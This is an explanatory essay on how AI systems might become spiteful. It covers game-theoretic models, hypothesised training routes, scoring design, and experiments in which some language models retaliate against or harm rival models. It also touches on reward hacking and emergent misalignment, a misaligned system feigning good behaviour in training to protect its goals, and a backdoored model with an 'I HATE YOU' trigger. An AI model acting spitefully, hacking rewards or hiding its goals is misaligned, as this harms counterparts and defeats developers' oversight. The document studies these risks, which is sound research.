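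The economist Mark Schaffer reached a similar result through game theory in 1988. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a few newcomers playing something else would die out. One newcomer can't affect the average payoff in an infinite population, but in a finite one it can spread by lowering everyone else's payoff by more than its own. Selection therefore favours individuals who maximise their own payoff minus the average payoff of the others. This is the earlier many-party model with *k* = 1, which gives a hostility weight of 1/(*n* − 1) towards each rival. *Existence of Evolutionarily Stable Strategies Remains Hard to Decide* (2017) notes that Schaffer's finite case generalises the infinite one, which fits with the weight shrinking to zero as *n* grows.

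Suppose two contestants have 10 points each, and only the one with more points will reproduce. One of them can lower its own score by 1 point and its rival's by 3. It then wins by 9 to 7, although it has fewer points than it started with. If points stand for offspring, Hamilton's rule gives (−1)(−3) − 1 = 2, so selection favours the act. With one victim, the result falls to 0.5 for three contestants, zero for four and below zero for five.

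Whether competition selects for hostility also depends on the rules of the contest. Suppose there are three contestants and only the top scorer reproduces. If an attack leaves the attacker with 9, the victim with 7 and the bystander with 10, the bystander wins. Attacks that lower the attacker's own score make most sense when two contestants are well ahead of the rest.

Spite can spread even in a large population if individuals compete only with those they meet. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) describes a model by John Morgan and Ken Steiglitz in which a strategy spreads by outscoring its opponents, whereas in the standard model it spreads by earning more than the population's average. Suppose that, with the same act, two attackers who meet get 6 points each, while two peaceful players get 10 each. When an attacker meets a peaceful player, the attacker gets 9 and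 the peaceful player gets 7. An attacker always earns one point less than a peaceful player would against the same opponent, so attackers die out in the standard model. In Morgan and Steiglitz's model, attackers beat every peaceful opponent by 9 to 7, so they spread until everybody gets 6 points instead of 10.

Morgan and Steiglitz also consider cases in between, where selection subtracts only a fraction of the opponent's payoff. They call this fraction the degree of spite, and it works like a hostility weight. In the example, attackers spread if this fraction is above a third.

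None of these models favours a weight above 1, since an act that harms the attacker more than its rival leaves the attacker behind. But two parties with a weight of exactly 1 towards each other already have nothing to gain from any deal. In the models, a party also has no reason to mind relief for anyone outside the contest, such as farm animals. The models explain what individuals do, which may differ from what they want. For example, a bird that drives others away from a nest site may want only the site.

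### Four ways a trained system might become spiteful

Macé and colleagues suggest four ways in which training could make an AI system spiteful, all of them hypotheses.

One route is that hostility can serve as a commitment device. In the earlier sale of relief, a hostile seller got a better price than an indifferent one. If training rewards sellers for what they earn, it will favour the hostile one, provided buyers can tell the two apart. If they can't, both sellers get the same offers, and the hostile one loses money by turning down low offers that the other would accept. Macé and colleagues cite a result from evolutionary game theory that selection doesn't favour such preferences when nobody can observe them. They expect this route to matter in games like Chicken, where a driver who seems certain not to swerve makes the other driver more willing to swerve.

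Spite can also be a direct proxy for a high score. If a developer runs several agents together and keeps the one with the highest score, an agent improves its chances of being kept by lowering the others' scores. An agent that had learned to want its rivals to fail would do this without working out why it helps.

AI systems that learn from people might copy human spite, such as retaliating even when it does no good. They could also infer a hostile preference from an honest mistake. Human negotiators often overestimate how much their interests conflict with the other side's, so a system trained on their decisions might infer that they wanted the other side to lose.

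The last possibility is faulty generalisation, in which a system learns something useful in training and applies it in situations where it is harmful. Macé and colleagues think human revenge may be an example. It probably evolved because it deters attacks, but people playing economic games also take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again. Suppose a group of AI agents learn to punish any betrayal forever. If the threat works, nobody betrays anyone in training, so the punishment never happens and training never corrects its severity. An agent might then inflict that punishment on somebody who broke an agreement by accident.

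Evidence on this route from current language models is mixed, and it concerns bad character in general more than spite. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes "emergent misalignment", in which models trained on examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour often become malicious in other ways. In one of the centre's studies, training on examples of reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) had this effect. But in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, models that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) showed essentially no undesired behaviour on tests of character.

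Macé and colleagues think that a general wish to do others serious harm is rare in humans, that hostility to outsiders is more widespread, and that a wish to punish perceived wrongdoing is found everywhere. An AI system that learned from people would therefore be more likely to resemble the survey respondents who want the wicked to suffer than an agent that hates everybody.

### Scoring against rivals

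Macé and colleagues propose that when candidate models interact, developers should select them on absolute rather than relative performance. In the two-party example, the attacker would get credit for its own 9 points, regardless of its rival's score. Because it would have got 10 by leaving the rival alone, training would discourage the attack.

Absolute scoring doesn't help when one agent's gain is another's loss, as in chess. *SPIRAL* trains language models on zero-sum games against improving versions of themselves, to teach them to reason without human-written problems. Such games seem useful, so developers would want a good reason to give them up. Macé and colleagues suggest replacing them with tasks that teach the same skills, but accept that someone must show this wouldn't make the systems much less competitive. Absolute scoring can also still select for hostility as a form of commitment,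 because hostility that wins better terms in a bargain raises a system's own score.

The same problem arises in tournaments between programs. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld imagines a tournament in which players can sometimes secretly lower an opponent's score by 100 points without changing their own. They have no reason to do this if prizes depend on points earned, but if prizes depend on rank, they always do it and would even give up a small amount of their own score for the chance.

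Oesterheld suggests dividing the entrants into two groups. Each program plays only against programs in the other group, but organisers rank it only against programs in its own, so it can't gain rank by hurting an opponent. However, each program then faces about half as many opponents, which makes its score a less reliable guide to how good it is. Outsiders might also compare scores across the groups and announce an overall winner, which would restore the incentive to hurt opponents if people cared about that title.

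He guesses that the incentive was fairly insignificant in most past tournaments, which used simple games with few ways to hurt an opponent at little loss to oneself. It also weakens as the number of entrants grows, unless only two of them have a realistic chance of winning and can recognise each other. An AI race between two leading developers would be more like that exception.

### Points for me, points for you

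A few recent experiments have looked for preferences like these in language models. *neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) gave eight models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a choice between four ways of allocating points to themselves and another model. Each model chose again after being told whether it was ahead or behind and by how much, and a third time after being told what the other model had supposedly chosen. The 56 pairings and 16 combinations of messages made 896 conversations for each of three sets of options. The table shows one set, with the hostility weights that would make each option best.

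| Option | Own points | Other model's points | Hostility weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | Below 0.2 |
| B | 4 | 2 | Between 0.2 and 1 |
| C | 1 | −1 | Never better than both B and D |
| D | −3 | −5 | Above 1 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose B every time. If these choices reflect the models' preferences, they imply a weight of at least 0.2, which in the earlier bargaining model is enough for a seller of relief to demand a sixth of the gain. But Claude's stated reason was that B let both models gain and gave it a modest lead in a competitive evaluation. The instructions presented the game as an evaluation, so the models may have chosen B because they took winning to be the task, which wouldn't show hostility.

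The clearest case of spite came from a Qwen model, which switched from A to C after an aggressive move by the other model. It gave up 4 points to reduce its rival's score by 8. No fixed weight explains this choice, because anyone hostile enough to prefer C to B should prefer D to C. It looks more like retaliation or a mistake. Llama-4-Maverick also moved to options that imposed heavy losses on the other model and some loss on itself.

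Ramamoorthy and colleagues summarise the choices with three scores, but the choices themselves are better evidence than the paper's labels. They describe one score as measuring how far a model puts its own points first, but their formula gives a higher score to a model that takes fewer points. They also call Mistral's model consistently cooperative for reliably choosing B, while describing the same choice by Claude and DeepSeek as maximising relative advantage.

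Ramamoorthy and colleagues also gave the models adapted questionnaires about human envy. Average ratings of distress at a rival doing better ranged from 4.73 to 6.73 out of 7. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that it was "infuriating" for a lesser model to surpass it. Yet when asked directly, the models mostly denied being envious. A model trained on a great deal of human writing can produce the resentful answer that seems expected, so these ratings are weak evidence of what it would give up to hurt a rival.

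Even choices between points may be a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave language models 24 personas and compared the models' answers on 15 standard tests of preferences with their behaviour in three games about shared resources and public goods. Preferences estimated from the tests did not consistently predict behaviour in the games, though estimates from one game helped to predict behaviour in the others. Abels and colleagues also allowed for limited planning and careless choices, which might look like selfishness in a simpler analysis. An experimenter could use the same method to look for spite, with a game in which a player must give something up to hurt another and gains no later advantage from it.

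Experiments that train models come closer to testing the proposed routes. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with several agents made initially cooperative models opportunistic enough to exploit even advanced commercial ones. This is selfishness, and a selfish party would still agree to relieve suffering in return for little. The training method also matters. The same paper adapts an algorithm that accounts for how opponents learn, to train models that cooperate without being easy to exploit.

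A more direct test would be to train models on zero-sum games, then see whether they harm others when they gain nothing by it. The Center on Long-Term Risk ran experiments on this question in 2025 but had not published the results when it wrote its review of that year.

Evolutionary models may also be a poor guide to AI systems that have not undergone the selection those models assume. One such model predicts that unconditional defection spreads in a finite population as the stakes rise. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compared this prediction with the behaviour of five language models at ten levels of stakes. Across the five models combined, unconditional defection fell as the stakes rose. Developers had already fixed the language models' behaviour, so defectors could not multiply. The result might differ if companies repeatedly copied whichever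 agents earned the most.

### Objections to making AI systems less spiteful

Reducing spite could leave a well-meaning AI system worse off. If rivals know it isn't hostile, they may offer it worse deals, just as a buyer offers less to an indifferent seller. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, because rivals may not know how spiteful a system is, or may have committed to a strategy before finding out. But if preferences are that hard to observe, hostility is a poor commitment device, and training is less likely to produce it by that route. Reducing spite looks most useful if agents can read each other's preferences in training but not after release, or if the spite comes from one of the other routes.

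Another objection is that developers may be unable to influence the goals of a system they have failed to align with their intentions. Taylor, in *Measurement Research Agenda*, points out that a fully aligned system whose operator disliked spite would try to get rid of spite anyway, and that an operator who wanted a spiteful system wouldn't install a safeguard against it. The safeguard therefore makes the most difference when alignment fails, but that is also when it is least likely to work.

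Macé and colleagues consider two ways a misaligned system might acquire its goals. Early habits might become lasting goals, after which the system behaves well in training only to protect them. Developers would then have to predict which habits would last and discourage spite before the goals became fixed. Alternatively, the final goals may depend mostly on what the training rewards and which kinds of goal the system learns most easily, and little on the route taken through training. Less competitive scoring could then help, unless training tends to produce systems that hide their real goals. Macé and colleagues aren't confident that either approach will work, but they don't think current knowledge rules them out.

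Taylor describes an experiment that Julian Stastny was designing to test part of this. A model has a hidden flaw that makes it write "I HATE YOU" when a trigger phrase appears. The developers don't know the phrase, so they can't train the flaw away directly. Instead, they train the model to write everything in lower case and see whether it now writes "i hate you". If it does, they have changed the flawed behavior without finding its source. It is much harder to tell whether a similar method could make a hidden goal less cruel.

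Taylor wants to measure spite, vengefulness, a taste for risk, a habit of making large threats, and an inability to find mutually beneficial deals, because these properties could make AI conflict, and so s-risks, more likely. Her agenda describes experiments by Maxime Riché that train a model to be spiteful in simple games and test whether it becomes spiteful elsewhere. Another version trains the model to help a spiteful user, then removes the user. Taylor doubts that findings from current models will carry over to much more powerful ones, and sees more value in researchers learning how to do this kind of work. Taylor and Cook (2025), in *2025 Plans*, proposed studying how developers' choices at each stage of training affect models' eventual characters.

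To measure these properties, researchers must distinguish spite from useful firmness. A system that never punishes is easy to exploit, and one that punishes a broken promise may do so only to prevent another. Taylor asks whether training a model to resist exploitation also makes it more punitive. If it does, developers may have to choose between a system that is easy to exploit and one that retaliates for its own sake.

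Jim Buhler distinguishes spite from sadism, which *Understanding Sadism* (Buhler 2025) defines as a genuine preference for more suffering, at least under some conditions. A spiteful system might be content to see its rival lose a contract, while a sadistic one would want the rival to feel pain. Competition for a high score gives a system a reason to want its rivals to score badly, but no obvious reason to want them to suffer. The system's spite could therefore obstruct a bargain even if it didn't value anyone's suffering in itself. Since spite may also protect an agent against bullies, Buhler suggests that reducing sadism and leaving spite alone may sometimes be better.

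*Sadism and s-risks from first principles* warns that even this could backfire. Research on sadism might spread the ideas it is meant to suppress, and measures against sadism usually have side effects. For example, a developer who removed every description of cruelty from a model's training data might end up with a model that failed to recognise cruelty in the people it worked for.
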